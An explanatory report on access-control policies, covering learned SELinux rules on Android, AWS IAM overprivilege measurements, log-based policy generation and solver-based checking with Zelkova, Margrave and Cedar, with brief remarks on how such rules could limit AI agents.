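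EASEAndroid started with the manufacturer's existing policy and 17 patterns from nine known attack tools. It then classified new patterns in three ways. It looked at what else the same program had done and which other programs had done the same thing. It measured how close the pattern was to an existing permission or prohibition. It also checked which known patterns tended to appear within ten minutes of the new one, since an attack usually takes several steps. It used the patterns classified in each round as evidence in the next.

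By the end of the year, EASEAndroid had correctly identified 336 legitimate patterns and 2,182 malicious ones, misclassified 106, and left 906 undecided. At least 62% of the patterns were malicious, so an engineer who ran audit2allow on the whole collection would have generated rules that mostly allowed malicious behavior.

EASEAndroid turned the legitimate patterns into 51 permission rules, and analysts had independently allowed the same accesses in a later version of the policy. It also handled the time-zone files properly, detecting that several programs were reading from the same folder, creating a new label for that folder and giving the programs access to nothing else. It generated 280 prohibitions from the malicious patterns, and 52 of them appeared in the later policy.

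The system still needed people to check its less certain results. With the loosest settings, it left 9% of patterns undecided, but 41% of those it classified as legitimate were malicious. With the strictest settings, it classified no malicious patterns as legitimate, but left 38% undecided. Mistakes also spread because each round of learning used the previous round's results. Four harmless patterns wrongly classified as malicious in February had led to 72 such errors by December. Wang judged correctness by the later policy and the analysts' opinions, so the results show how well EASEAndroid matched experts' judgments, including any mistaken ones.

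### What carries over to AI agents

The number of legitimate patterns that EASEAndroid found rose from 226 in February to 330 in August, but only six more were added by December. A phone's built-in programs do much the same things every day, so they eventually make few new kinds of requests. The number of malicious patterns kept rising all year. So on a fixed platform, a new kind of request becomes more suspicious the longer the system has been running.

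An agent that only processes refunds might behave similarly. A general-purpose agent would not, because its user may ask for something new that requires a tool call no log contains. An action that was legitimate in a hundred logged tasks, such as sending money, may also be theft in the next. This limits what anyone can learn from agents' logs, however many there are.

Android makes decisions that depend on what the user wants outside SELinux. When an app asks for the phone's location, it contacts a service called the location manager, which checks whether the user has given that app permission. Im and colleagues explain that SELinux prevents other processes from reaching the GPS device directly. The SELinux policy is the same for every owner and can't change while the phone is running, so it couldn't record one person's choice about one app.

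The same division would suit agents. Experts could write fixed rules that keep an agent's process away from stored passwords and from any route around its enforcement point, and could add prohibitions that no generated policy may override. Those rules would apply to every task, so the work of getting them right would benefit many users, as it did on Android. They would not cover decisions that depend on what a particular user wants, such as whether to pay a refund.

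## AWS IAM: how much more access policies grant than software needs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, databases and computing power over the internet. Its Identity and Access Management system, IAM, checks each request against the customer's policies. Like SELinux, IAM refuses anything that no rule allows. But AWS customers have to write or choose policies for their own programs, whereas Google writes most of the policy for an Android phone. IAM is widely used and supports ABAC, since its rules can depend on attributes, but many customers use it mainly with roles.

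### Policy statements and how they combine

An IAM policy is a list of statements in JSON. Each statement has an effect (Allow or Deny), one or more actions, the resources it covers and, optionally, conditions. The name of an action combines a service and an operation. For example, `s3:GetObject` reads a file from S3, AWS's file storage service. This statement would let a hospital's program read discharge letters, but only from the hospital's own network:

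```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::hospital-letters/discharge/*",
  "Condition": {
    "IpAddress": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" }
  }
}
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that covers every file in the folder. The statement doesn't name the program, because the hospital attaches the policy to the program's identity, usually an IAM role. Here, "role" means an identity with its own policies that a person or program takes on temporarily, not a job title.

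Several policies can apply to one request. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a customer can attach policies to identities and to resources, and either kind can usually allow a request within one account. Other policies only limit what these can allow. A permissions boundary limits one identity, and a service control policy limits whole accounts. If the program's own policy allows it to read and delete letters, but its boundary allows only reading and writing, the program can only read. A Deny statement in any of these policies overrides every Allow.

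Unlike in XACML, the hospital therefore doesn't have to choose a combining algorithm. An auditor still has to read all the policies together, and different people may maintain them. AWS tells users to ask their administrator whether a service control policy is blocking them.

### Tags as attributes

AWS calls its attributes tags. A tag is a name with a value, such as `access-project = Heart`, that a customer attaches to an identity or a resource. AWS's *Define permissions based on attributes with ABAC authorization* gives the example of a company with three projects called Heart, Star and Lightning. With role-based policies, an administrator lists each project's servers and updates the list whenever a project adds one. With tags, one statement is enough for all three:

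```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ec2:StartInstances", "ec2:StopInstances"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceTag/access-project":
        "${aws:PrincipalTag/access-project}"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition compares the server's project with the requester's, just as the ward rule compares two wards. A fourth project would need a new role with its own tag, but no change to the policy.

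Suppose a developer on Heart may also edit server tags. The developer can change the tag on one of Star's servers from Star to Heart and then shut the server down. IAM has applied the rule correctly, and nobody has changed the policy. A developer who can edit the tags of IAM roles could change their own role's tag to Star and gain access to all of Star's servers at once. Island's *The True Power of AWS Tags* describes the same attack on databases and calls such privilege escalation "pretty easy".

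The remedy is a second policy that protects the tags. The policy in AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* lets only an administrator change a project tag once it is set. Other people can tag an untagged resource only with their own project, and people without a project tag can't edit tags at all. The policy has to list each service's tagging actions, whose names vary (`ec2:CreateTags`, `iam:TagRole`, `rds:AddTagsToResource`). Protecting the tags of four services took 2,859 of the 5,120 characters that AWS then allowed in such a policy. AWS estimated that between 4 and 18 more services would fit, and a customer could apply at most five such policies to a group of accounts.

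Some services also gave administrators little control over tags. In 2020, only about 43% of the permissions for creating resources let an administrator control which tags a new resource received. *The state of ABAC on AWS (in 2024)*, a practitioner's review on ramimac.me, reports that the share had risen to about 58%, and describes tags as useful but hard to recommend broadly.

### More than 20,000 actions

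Most customers run into difficulty before they consider tags, because they first have to find out which actions a program needs. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) at AWS count over 20,000 actions in more than 400 services. AWS added 24 services and 1,760 operations in 2025, or nearly five operations a day.

A program's code doesn't always show which permissions it needs. Suppose a program saves a file to S3, which is set to encrypt it with a key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). The code contains a single call, which requires the permission `s3:PutObject`. S3 then requests a key on the program's behalf, so the policy must also allow `kms:GenerateDataKey`. A developer who wrote the policy by reading the code would probably leave out the second permission, and the upload would fail.

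AWS offers 1,473 ready-made policies, called managed policies, for common needs such as read-only access to S3. They typically allow more than any one program requires. AWS recommends starting with them and gradually removing permissions the program doesn't need. Filieri and colleagues write that choosing the right ones is itself a chore, so developers attach a very broad one, such as `AdministratorAccess`, and put off narrowing it indefinitely.

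A customer who relies on managed policies also depends on AWS to maintain them correctly. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how, in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read files in S3 to a managed policy for its support service, which was supposed to allow access only to metadata.

### Overprivilege in 789 serverless applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured how much unneeded access developers grant in serverless applications. In these applications, the developer uploads small pieces of code, called functions, and the cloud provider runs each one when something triggers it. A photo website might have one function for uploads and another for deletions. AWS lets the developer give each function its own permissions.

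In October 2025, Yeboah-Duako and Datta searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects labelled "serverless" with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. They kept those built with the Serverless Framework, a popular tool, because its configuration file can contain the IAM policy. They then removed applications that had no policy, used another cloud or programming language, or caused technical errors. This left 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

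The PrivLess program examines the code without running it. It finds each call to an AWS service and looks up the permission that the call requires in a table compiled from AWS's documentation. It then drops any permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works with the existing policy. It also adds some granted permissions that the function might need in ways the code doesn't show. Any granted permission that isn't on the resulting list counts as excess.

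This method suits ordinary software better than AI agents, whose code shows which tools they can call but not which ones a task requires.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%. In their introduction, Yeboah-Duako and Datta report averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 needed per application. Their results section instead gives averages of 683.37 and 2.40, which roughly match the reported totals of 538,390 granted and 1,896 needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The medians describe ordinary applications better because a few very broad policies dominate the averages.

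#### The task-list application

One of the applications manages a list of tasks in a database table. Its five functions create, list, get, update and delete tasks. The developer wrote one policy for all five, with six permissions on the table.

| Permission | Function that needs it |
|---|---|
| `dynamodb:PutItem` | Create |
| `dynamodb:Scan` | List |
| `dynamodb:GetItem` | Get |
| `dynamodb:UpdateItem` | Update |
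| `dynamodb:DeleteItem` | Delete |
| `dynamodb:Query` | None |

Five functions have six permissions each, but each needs only one, so 25 of the 30 grants (83.3%) are unnecessary. An attacker who takes control of the function that lists tasks, for example through a malicious software library, can also alter or delete every task.

A developer who reviewed this policy would probably notice only that nothing uses `Query`. Removing `Query` would still leave 25 grants, 20 of them unnecessary. Most of the excess comes from sharing one policy among functions with different jobs, and the developer can remove that excess only by writing five policies.

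#### Wildcards and shared policies

A wildcard in the action field saves the developer from looking up individual actions. `s3:*` allows every S3 action, and `*` alone allows every action in AWS. The 184 applications that used such wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions each, and the other 605 averaged 15. Less than a quarter of the applications therefore held about 98% of all the permissions.

A restaurant ordering application shows how policies come to grant more access than software needs. Its developer gave all 11 functions `codedeploy:*`, which covers 47 actions for installing new versions of software. Counted once per function, these actions make up 517 of the application's 570 grants. The functions never use them, because a separate deployment system does the installing.

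Wildcards in the resource field are even more common. Of the 789 applications, 354 had a policy statement that applied to every resource. A function with permission to read every file in S3 can read the files of unrelated programs in the same account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 700 S3 storage areas, to this pattern. Their counts of excess permissions don't include this problem, since reading one file and reading all of them both require `s3:GetObject`.

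In 699 applications (88.6%), a single policy covered all the functions, and these applications had 739 permissions on average. The 52 applications with only separate policies for each function averaged 23. Separate policies probably explain part of the difference, as the task list suggests, but developers who take the trouble to write them are probably also more careful in other ways, such as avoiding wildcards.

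#### How far to trust the numbers

The reported reductions are partly a result of how Yeboah-Duako and Datta count. One photo application has 18 functions that share 29 permissions, which they count as 18 × 29 = 522 grants. They count the 22 permissions the application needs once each, rather than once per function, and report that it could lose 95.8% of its access. But PrivLess would give those 22 permissions to every function, which makes 18 × 22 = 396 grants. If both are counted per function, the reduction is 24%. The averages for all 789 applications may be inflated in the same way. The task list isn't affected, because each of its functions needs a different permission.

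The 47.7% figure, however, may be too low. PrivLess found excess permissions in only 59.2% of the applications with action wildcards, even though hardly any program uses every action of a service. One reason could be PrivLess's second correction, which restores permissions that might be needed.

It is also unclear how well these applications represent the software businesses run. Many public projects are examples or templates, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe the task list as a standard starter application. Its author may have kept the policy simple for teaching and expected users to tighten it. Policies in a company's private code may be better because a security team reviews them, or worse because they have accumulated permissions for years. Even when a company uses a public project, an administrator may have replaced the policy, or a service control policy may block most of the excess,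 and the repository wouldn't show either. The potential harm also depends on what is in the account, which can't be determined from the code. A wildcard that does little harm in an empty account could expose every patient record if a hospital used it.

### Why no single misconfiguration rate exists

Security companies can see what their customers run, so their figures avoid some of these problems. The best-known figure comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. In 2022 it analysed more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts belonging to 200 organizations. It reported that 99% of cloud users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, which it defined as permissions unused for 60 days or more.

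By this definition, an identity apparently counts as overprivileged if it has even one permission that it didn't use for two months. A program that prepares the annual accounts would count, and so would an administrator who can restore a database from a backup, unless a database had recently failed. The figure shows that nearly all identities have some access they rarely or never use, but some of that access is there for good reason.

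Others tend to leave out the definition when they repeat the number. Security Boulevard's *Mismanaged IAM Can Lead to Data Breaches* reported the 99% without mentioning the 60 days. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the same percentage and number of identities, but describes the excessive permissions as "some unused for 60 days or more", so the 60 days no longer define what counts as excessive. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) then presented the figure alongside findings from 2025. The matching sample size suggests that the figure comes from the 2022 analysis.

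Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, is the newest large survey and covers thousands of organizations that use the company's monitoring products. It reports how common specific practices are but doesn't give a rate of overprivilege. For example, 30% of AWS users with an active access key, a password-like code for programs, had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. An old key is a risk because an attacker may have copied it at any time in those years, but its age doesn't indicate whether its owner has too many permissions.

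Datadog also found that 55% of organizations had a "data perimeter" in AWS, up from 40% in 2025. A data perimeter is a set of rules that accept a request only if it comes from a trusted account or network, so that a stolen key is useless elsewhere. These rules are attribute conditions, so more than half of the organizations in the sample use some attribute-based rules. Most write them for individual resources, and only 2.3% use service control policies, which could cover many accounts at once. Datadog counted an organization if any statement in its policies contained one of about a dozen condition names, such as `aws:SourceIp`, so the 55% may include organizations whose conditions are incorrect.

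The table compares what the three sources counted.

| Source | What it counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | Public serverless applications | The policy allows actions that the code doesn't seem to need | 47.7% |
| Unit 42 | Identities and resources in customers' accounts | A permission went unused for 60 days or more | 99% |
| Datadog | Organizations that use AWS | No policy has a data perimeter condition | 45% |

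Suppose a program deletes old files once a year. Unit 42 would count its permission to delete files as excessive for most of the year, while PrivLess would count it as necessary because the program's code contains the delete call. Datadog's test doesn't cover this permission.

Whether a figure counts identities or organizations matters just as much. Suppose 1% of all identities have a seriously wrong policy, the errors are independent, and each organization has 500 identities. About 99% of organizations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) would then have at least one such error. A company selling security products could truthfully report either 1% or 99%. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also cite a third kind of figure, that about 82% of enterprises report security problems from misconfigured policies. That figure depends on what the enterprises noticed and were willing to admit.

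The figures would be comparable if researchers agreed on a unit and a time limit, but they still wouldn't measure misconfiguration. A policy is misconfigured if it differs from what the organization intended, and most organizations have no complete record of what they intended. The same policy, which lets anyone on the internet read a folder, can be a serious mistake if the folder contains patient records and correct if it contains the pictures for the hospital's website. Researchers therefore measure something they can observe, such as unused permissions, and the result depends on which measure they choose.

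### Policies generated from usage logs

A program can find and remove unused permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the company's tool for this, IAM Access Analyzer. An administrator chooses a user or role and a period of up to 90 days. Access Analyzer reads CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, and drafts a policy with the actions it finds there. The administrator then adds any missing actions, replaces placeholders with specific resource names, attaches the new policy and removes the old, broad one.

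The draft is often incomplete. For some services, Access Analyzer lists individual actions, but for others it identifies only the service, and the administrator has to choose the actions. In October 2022 it could list actions for 142 services, up from 16 in April 2021, according to Classmethod, a Japanese technology company. It doesn't identify the individual actions for reading and writing files in S3. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, which lets a user pass a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail doesn't record it. An administrator who is unsure which actions to add may well use a wildcard, which restores some of the excess access.

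audit2allow, the SELinux tool, starts with denials and adds permissions. Access Analyzer works in the opposite direction, starting with broad access and removing what the program didn't use. It has to, because a new program can't do anything worth logging until somebody gives it permissions. Nobody knows yet which ones it needs, so the developer grants too many. Until the developer replaces the broad policy, anyone who takes over the program has all that access. The developer can reduce this danger by collecting the log in a test environment, but then the log contains only what the testers thought to try.

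A log can also include requests that the policy shouldn't allow. AWS says that policy generation reviews denied actions as well as successful ones, so the draft policy could apparently allow actions that an attacker tried and was denied, as can happen with audit2allow.

Rare actions are a bigger problem. The tutorial in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* bases the policy on the last seven days of activity, so the policy could block a program from sending monthly invoices. Even the maximum of 90 days can miss an annual task or a recovery procedure that runs only after a failure. A policy without the recovery permissions would seem to work until a hospital needed to restore its records. AWS nevertheless recommends the shortest possible period, because this makes the policy faster to generate.

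D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, tested a related method at AWS. Their tool narrows an existing policy instead of writing a new one. In their example, an instructor doesn't yet know what her teaching assistants will need, so she lets them use every S3 action that begins with `Get` on all the class files. After a practice run, the tool reduces this to `s3:GetObject` in the folder for the autumn term. It doesn't limit access to the exact files logged during that run, because then the assistants couldn't open the next student's homework. The new policy keeps the old one's structure, so the instructor can see what changed.

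D'Antoni et al. applied the tool to 11 roles that colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs for each. It removed 76% of the allowed actions on average, as counted by Zelkova, AWS's tool for analysing policies mathematically. One role went from 726 allowed actions to 20.

They then checked whether the tool removed too much. For six of the roles, a policy based on the first 5% of the log allowed every request in the full log. But for one role, a policy based on the first 10% allowed only 62% of the requests. The roles that needed more of the log had begun by creating resources or writing data, and only later deleted the resources or moved the data. When based on half of the log, all 11 policies allowed every request.

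This is a good result for routine work, but the test requests came from the same three months, so the test couldn't reveal problems with annual tasks. D'Antoni and colleagues also assume that the log contains no malicious requests and that a program doesn't need permissions it hasn't used. For Emma's class, the second assumption is reasonable if the practice run includes everything the assistants will do, so somebody has to remember to include late submissions and appeals.

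## Making policies checkable: solvers and smaller languages

A usage log records what people have done under a policy. An auditor also needs to know which requests the policy would allow, including ones nobody has made yet.

With roles, an auditor can look up who holds a permission, but with attributes the answer depends on every combination of the values in the rules. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and most attributes have more than two values. In a hospital with 20 wards, the nurse's ward and the patient's ward alone give 400 combinations. NIST suggests simulating the request for every known user, which avoids this growth because it tests only the people and records that exist today. So it won't show what happens when the hospital admits a nurse as a patient, unless a nurse is already a patient when the simulation runs.

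One option is to keep roles and combine them with attributes. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil's *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* describes three designs. In the first, the system uses attributes such as the time of day to choose a person's role, which lets an organization keep its existing roles. The second treats the role as another attribute, but auditing becomes harder with every attribute added. In the third, called role-centric, a request succeeds only if the person's role grants the permission and the attribute rules also allow the request. Attributes can then only remove access, so an auditor can look up the most that anyone in a role could do.

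For the hospital, this upper limit is loose. The nurse role has to include permission to read every patient's record, since any nurse might work on any ward. The auditor could quickly confirm that no nurse can change a bill, but would still have to analyse the attribute rules to find out whose records a nurse can read.

### Turning a policy into a formula

The alternative is to let a program do the analysis. Suppose the hospital finally writes the missing exception for staff who are treating an injured colleague. Four yes-or-no facts matter:

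- w: the nurse and the patient belong to the same ward
- s: the nurse is on shift
- e: the patient is an employee
- t: the nurse is treating the patient

Under the old policy, the staff-privacy rule overrides the ward rule. In the first draft of the new policy, somebody adds a rule that anyone treating a patient may read the record, whatever the other rules say:

```
old = w and s and not e
new = (w and s and not e) or t
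```

To find the requests that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, the hospital looks for values that make this formula true:

```
new and not old
```

If t is false, the two policies are identical and the formula is false, so t must be true. The new policy then allows the request regardless of the other facts, which leaves eight combinations. The old policy already allowed one of them (same ward, on shift, ordinary patient), so seven are newly allowed.

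| Same ward | On shift | Patient is an employee | Combinations | What the draft now allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Treating a colleague on one's own ward |
| No | Yes | Either | 2 | Treating a patient on another ward |
| Either | No | Either | 4 | Reading a patient's record while off shift |

The hospital wanted the change in the top row. It may also want the one in the middle row, for nurses who help out on other wards. It probably doesn't want nurses to read records from home in the evening, so somebody corrects the draft:

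```
fixed = w and s and (not e or t)
```

Now `fixed and not old` is true only when all four facts are true, which is the intended exception. The reverse formula, `old and not fixed`, is never true, because the old policy requires that the patient is not an employee, which already satisfies the bracket in the fixed policy. This proves that nobody lost access in any of the 16 combinations, without trying each one.

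A solver is a program that does this for much longer formulas. It chooses a value for one fact, works out what follows, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. It either finds values that make the formula true, which describe a concrete request, or proves that there are none. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also handle numbers and text. An SMT solver can compare the nurse's ward with the patient's ward as two unknown pieces of text, so one check covers 20 wards or 200. Some formulas still take too long to solve, and much of the work on checkable policies goes into avoiding them.

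### Margrave and the conference system

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that analyses policies written in a subset of XACML. Margrave stores a policy as a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in permit, deny or not applicable. In a diagram of the ward rule, the first question might be whether the wards match. If they don't, no further questions are needed, so one question settles half of all the combinations. Margrave also merges identical parts of the chart. In the worst case, the number of questions still grows exponentially, but for real policies it is usually much smaller.

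Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on Continue, a web program Krishnamurthi had written for managing submissions and reviews at academic conferences. Its policy had 50 yes-or-no variables and therefore about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. Testing a million of them per second would take 36 years. Margrave took about two seconds to build a diagram with 1,268 nodes. It then checked 12 properties, each in less time than the clock could measure, and compared two versions of the policy in two milliseconds. Some of the errors it found came from the way the researchers had modelled the policy, and others appeared to be real bugs in Continue.

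A property is a statement the policy should satisfy, such as "no student can assign final grades". In a smaller example about a university, this property failed in ways few people would think to test. The policy let students receive final grades and faculty assign them. Margrave found a request to receive and assign a grade at once. XACML allows an attribute to have several values, so the policy could permit the forbidden action along with the allowed one. The next counterexample was a faculty member who was also a student. Later, the university let relatives of faculty take courses. This broke another property, that nobody can both assign and receive final grades, because a professor married to another professor could now do both.

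Fisler and colleagues resolved these cases by adding constraints, for example that no faculty member is a student. Margrave takes such constraints as given. If the personnel database lists a lecturer who is taking an evening course, the proof no longer applies.

Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy when nobody has written any properties. In one version, a careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight newly permitted combinations, including this one:

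```
00101001 N->P
```

Each digit stands for one attribute value. The three 1s are "final grades", "assign" and "teaching assistant". The decision has changed from "not applicable" to "permit", so teaching assistants can now assign final grades.

Fisler and colleagues found most of the example's errors this way, but they knew what to look for. Eight lines are also easy to read, while a large edit to a real policy could produce thousands. They concede that the raw output isn't ready for end users. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides about a later version, lists among its principles that "you shouldn't have to be a logician to use formal methods".

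### Amazon's Zelkova

AWS policies rely heavily on text patterns, such as all file names that begin with `discharge/`, which are hard to express with a fixed set of yes-or-no variables. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how a tool called Zelkova translates such policies into formulas for SMT solvers. AWS also used Zelkova to count the permissions it had removed from roles. A policy's formula is true if at least one Allow statement matches the request and no Deny statement does.

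Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't. In one example, the first policy lets students read a course's exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova shows that the second policy allows everything the first does. The first doesn't allow everything the second does, because the second also lets students and anyone else on the internet read the class roster.

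Patterns can be hard for a solver even when a person can see the answer. For example, no text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each asterisk stands for any characters, because the first pattern is a stricter version of the second. Two leading solvers failed to solve this, so AWS built its own solver for patterns. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer, or returns "unknown" if none finishes in time. In a sample of a million checks that had a solution, the new solver was the fastest only 525 times, but in those cases it was often the only one that finished.

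Such failures were rare. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that the solver cvc5 now handles about a billion calls a day for Amazon, for policy analysis and several other products.

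Backes and colleagues describe the kinds of mistakes Zelkova finds but don't count them. One involves a message queue that should accept messages from a single source. A policy writer might try to express this with the condition `ArnEquals` or with `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`. The two look almost the same, but the second is also true when the request names no source, so anyone can send messages. This is the same missing-attribute problem as in XACML, and a solver catches it because its analysis includes requests without the attribute. AWS's internal audit tools run such checks on its own accounts and automatically open a ticket for the owner of a faulty policy.

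#### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS decides many requests by evaluating several policies together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining Zelkova's separate analyses can give the wrong result.

In one example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a photo owned by account 222. Ace's own policy allows it. If the photo store has no policy, AWS refuses the request. If the store's policy allows account 111 as a whole, AWS grants it, because the account has passed its access on to Ace. But in both cases, Zelkova finds that Ace's policy allows the request and the store's policy doesn't, since even the policy that allows account 111 doesn't mention Ace. Because these two results are the same each time, no rule for combining them can match AWS's decision in both cases.

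Barnett and colleagues solved this by asking about the store's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with account 111. They compared their model with AWS's real authorization engine on about 1,500 test cases, and the two agreed on all of them. A program that followed AWS's public documentation got two kinds of cases wrong, so even a customer who had read the documentation carefully could have misjudged a policy. AWS corrected the documentation.

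AWS has also used proofs to verify the engine that makes access decisions. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes the four-year project to do this for an engine that AWS invokes a billion times per second. Verification helps ensure that an update to the engine changes only what its developers intended. It doesn't correct a customer's faulty policy, which the engine will still apply as written.

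### Cedar

AWS had to analyse a policy language that already existed. With Cedar, Amazon designed a language so that solvers could analyse it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, wanted it to be expressive, fast, safe and analysable, and they accept that the first goal conflicts with the others. The corrected hospital policy could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
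when { principal.ward == resource.ward && principal.onShift };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.patientIsStaff }
unless { principal in resource.treatingStaff };
```

Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`. A policy can compare values, do simple arithmetic, match basic text patterns and test whether somebody belongs to a group. It has no general loops and can't change data, so every evaluation finishes and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

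Because of these limits, the application has to do some of the work. Suppose the hospital allows a prescription to be changed only if the patient's treating staff includes two senior nurses. Cedar can't count them, so the records program has to do so and pass the result to Cedar as an attribute. A solver treats that attribute as an input, so its proof doesn't cover mistakes in the count.

#### The validator and missing data

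Cedar also has a validator, which checks policies against a schema. The schema lists the types of people and resources, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. The validator rejects a misspelled attribute and warns about a rule that can never match. If an attribute is optional, the policy has to check that it is present before using it.

This matters because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's authorizer ignores a policy that produces an error. Suppose an admissions clerk leaves `patientIsStaff` empty, and nobody has validated the policy. The `forbid` rule produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the ward rule allows access to the record, as could happen under XACML.

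If the schema marks the attribute as optional, the validator requires the author to test whether it exists. The obvious rule is "if the attribute exists and is true, forbid", which still lets the record open when the attribute is missing. The author should forbid access in that case too, but the validator accepts both versions.

#### Proofs in Lean and the analyser

Cutler and colleagues described Cedar's rules in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that Cedar always refuses a request that matches a `forbid`, that it never allows a request without a matching `permit`, and that the validator rules out certain errors. To save time, Cedar skips policies that are irrelevant to a request, and they proved that this never changes a decision.

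Writing the proofs exposed several bugs in the design. Applications run a separate version written in another language, Rust, so Cutler and colleagues also feed random policies and requests to both versions and compare the results. This testing found nearly two dozen more bugs.

Cedar has an analyser that answers questions about particular policies by translating the policies for an SMT solver. The translation is sound, so if the analyser reports that two policies are equivalent, they are. It is also complete, so every difference the analyser reports is real, and decidable, so a solver can in principle always reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all three properties. They had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were still working on a computer-checked proof.

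Cedar doesn't allow membership loops, such as team A belonging to team B while B belongs to A. Without that rule, a solver might report a difference between policies that depends on such a loop. A rule against loops among all possible teams would prevent this false alarm, but rules that general can keep a solver running forever. The analyser instead applies the rule only to the limited number of people, teams and resources that a given policy refers to. This is enough to exclude the false alarms, and the solver can still finish.

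Cutler and colleagues illustrate the analyser with a program for shared to-do lists. One rule lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer replaces both with a single rule that excludes interns. The analyser returns a counterexample, an intern called Aaron who can no longer see his own lists. In tests on three sample applications, such comparisons took 75 milliseconds on average. This kind of check suits a developer who is tidying up a policy, because the analyser compares the new version with the old one and the developer doesn't have to write a separate property to check.

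### Zanzibar, OpenFGA and Rego

Google built Zanzibar to manage permissions for its cloud products. It derives access from stored relations, for example that Ana owns a folder and that the folder contains a document. Zanzibar is proprietary, but it has several open-source successors, including OpenFGA. In OpenFGA's notation, the hospital could let a ward's nurses read its records like this:

```
type ward
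  relations
    define nurse: [user]

type record
  relations
    define ward: [ward]
    define can_read: nurse from ward
```

The wards fit this form well, but the shift condition doesn't. Cutler and colleagues write that Zanzibar has no support for attribute rules. If the hospital used relations alone, it would have to add and remove a relation for each nurse at every change of shift, just as it would have to edit names on access lists. Zanzibar works well for shared documents, where access mostly depends on who owns a file, who belongs to a group and which folder contains what.

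Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent decision engine, is more expressive. It derives from Datalog, a language for querying databases, and a Rego policy could count the senior nurses itself. Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so each policy author defines them and decides which takes precedence. A reader who finds a rule called `deny` has to check the rest of the policy to see whether that rule overrides anything.

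This freedom makes Rego hard to analyse. Mathematicians have proved that no method can determine in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Many ordinary Rego policies are much simpler than the worst case, so a tool could still check some of them. But people who write Rego policies can't count on getting an answer, whereas people who write Cedar policies almost always can.

| Language | Rules over attributes | When rules conflict | Checking whether two policies are equivalent |
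|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Yes | The author chooses a combining algorithm | Tools cover parts of the language |
| Cedar | Yes | `forbid` always wins | A sound and complete translation covers the language |
| Zanzibar | No | The author can define one relation as excluding another | No deep analysis so far, but it may be possible |
| Rego | Yes | The author programs the precedence | No method is known to work in general |

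Cutler and colleagues also compared the languages' speed. In three sample applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Amazon when they developed Cedar, and they tested OpenFGA with a data store that its developers intended mainly for debugging. The absolute differences are small. In a document-sharing application with 50 users, groups, documents and folders, a typical decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar, 219 in OpenFGA and 676 in Rego. If the enforcement point has to contact the decision point over a network, the user is unlikely to notice the difference.

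### Who states the property

A solver can compare a policy with an earlier version or check it against a stated property, but it can't determine whether the earlier version was right or whether the property is the one the hospital needs. Fisler and colleagues wrote in 2005 that lists of properties are rarely complete.

Zelkova lets customers write properties in the policy language, so they don't have to learn another notation. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university wants its files to be readable only from its own network. The administrator writes a second policy as an upper limit, and Zelkova checks that the real policy allows nothing beyond it. The limit needs one statement that allows reading from the university's network and another that allows every other action from anywhere. Without the second statement, Zelkova would report every policy that lets people upload a file.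 The statement does no harm because the university never puts the limit into force. An administrator would have to understand the method quite well to write the second statement.

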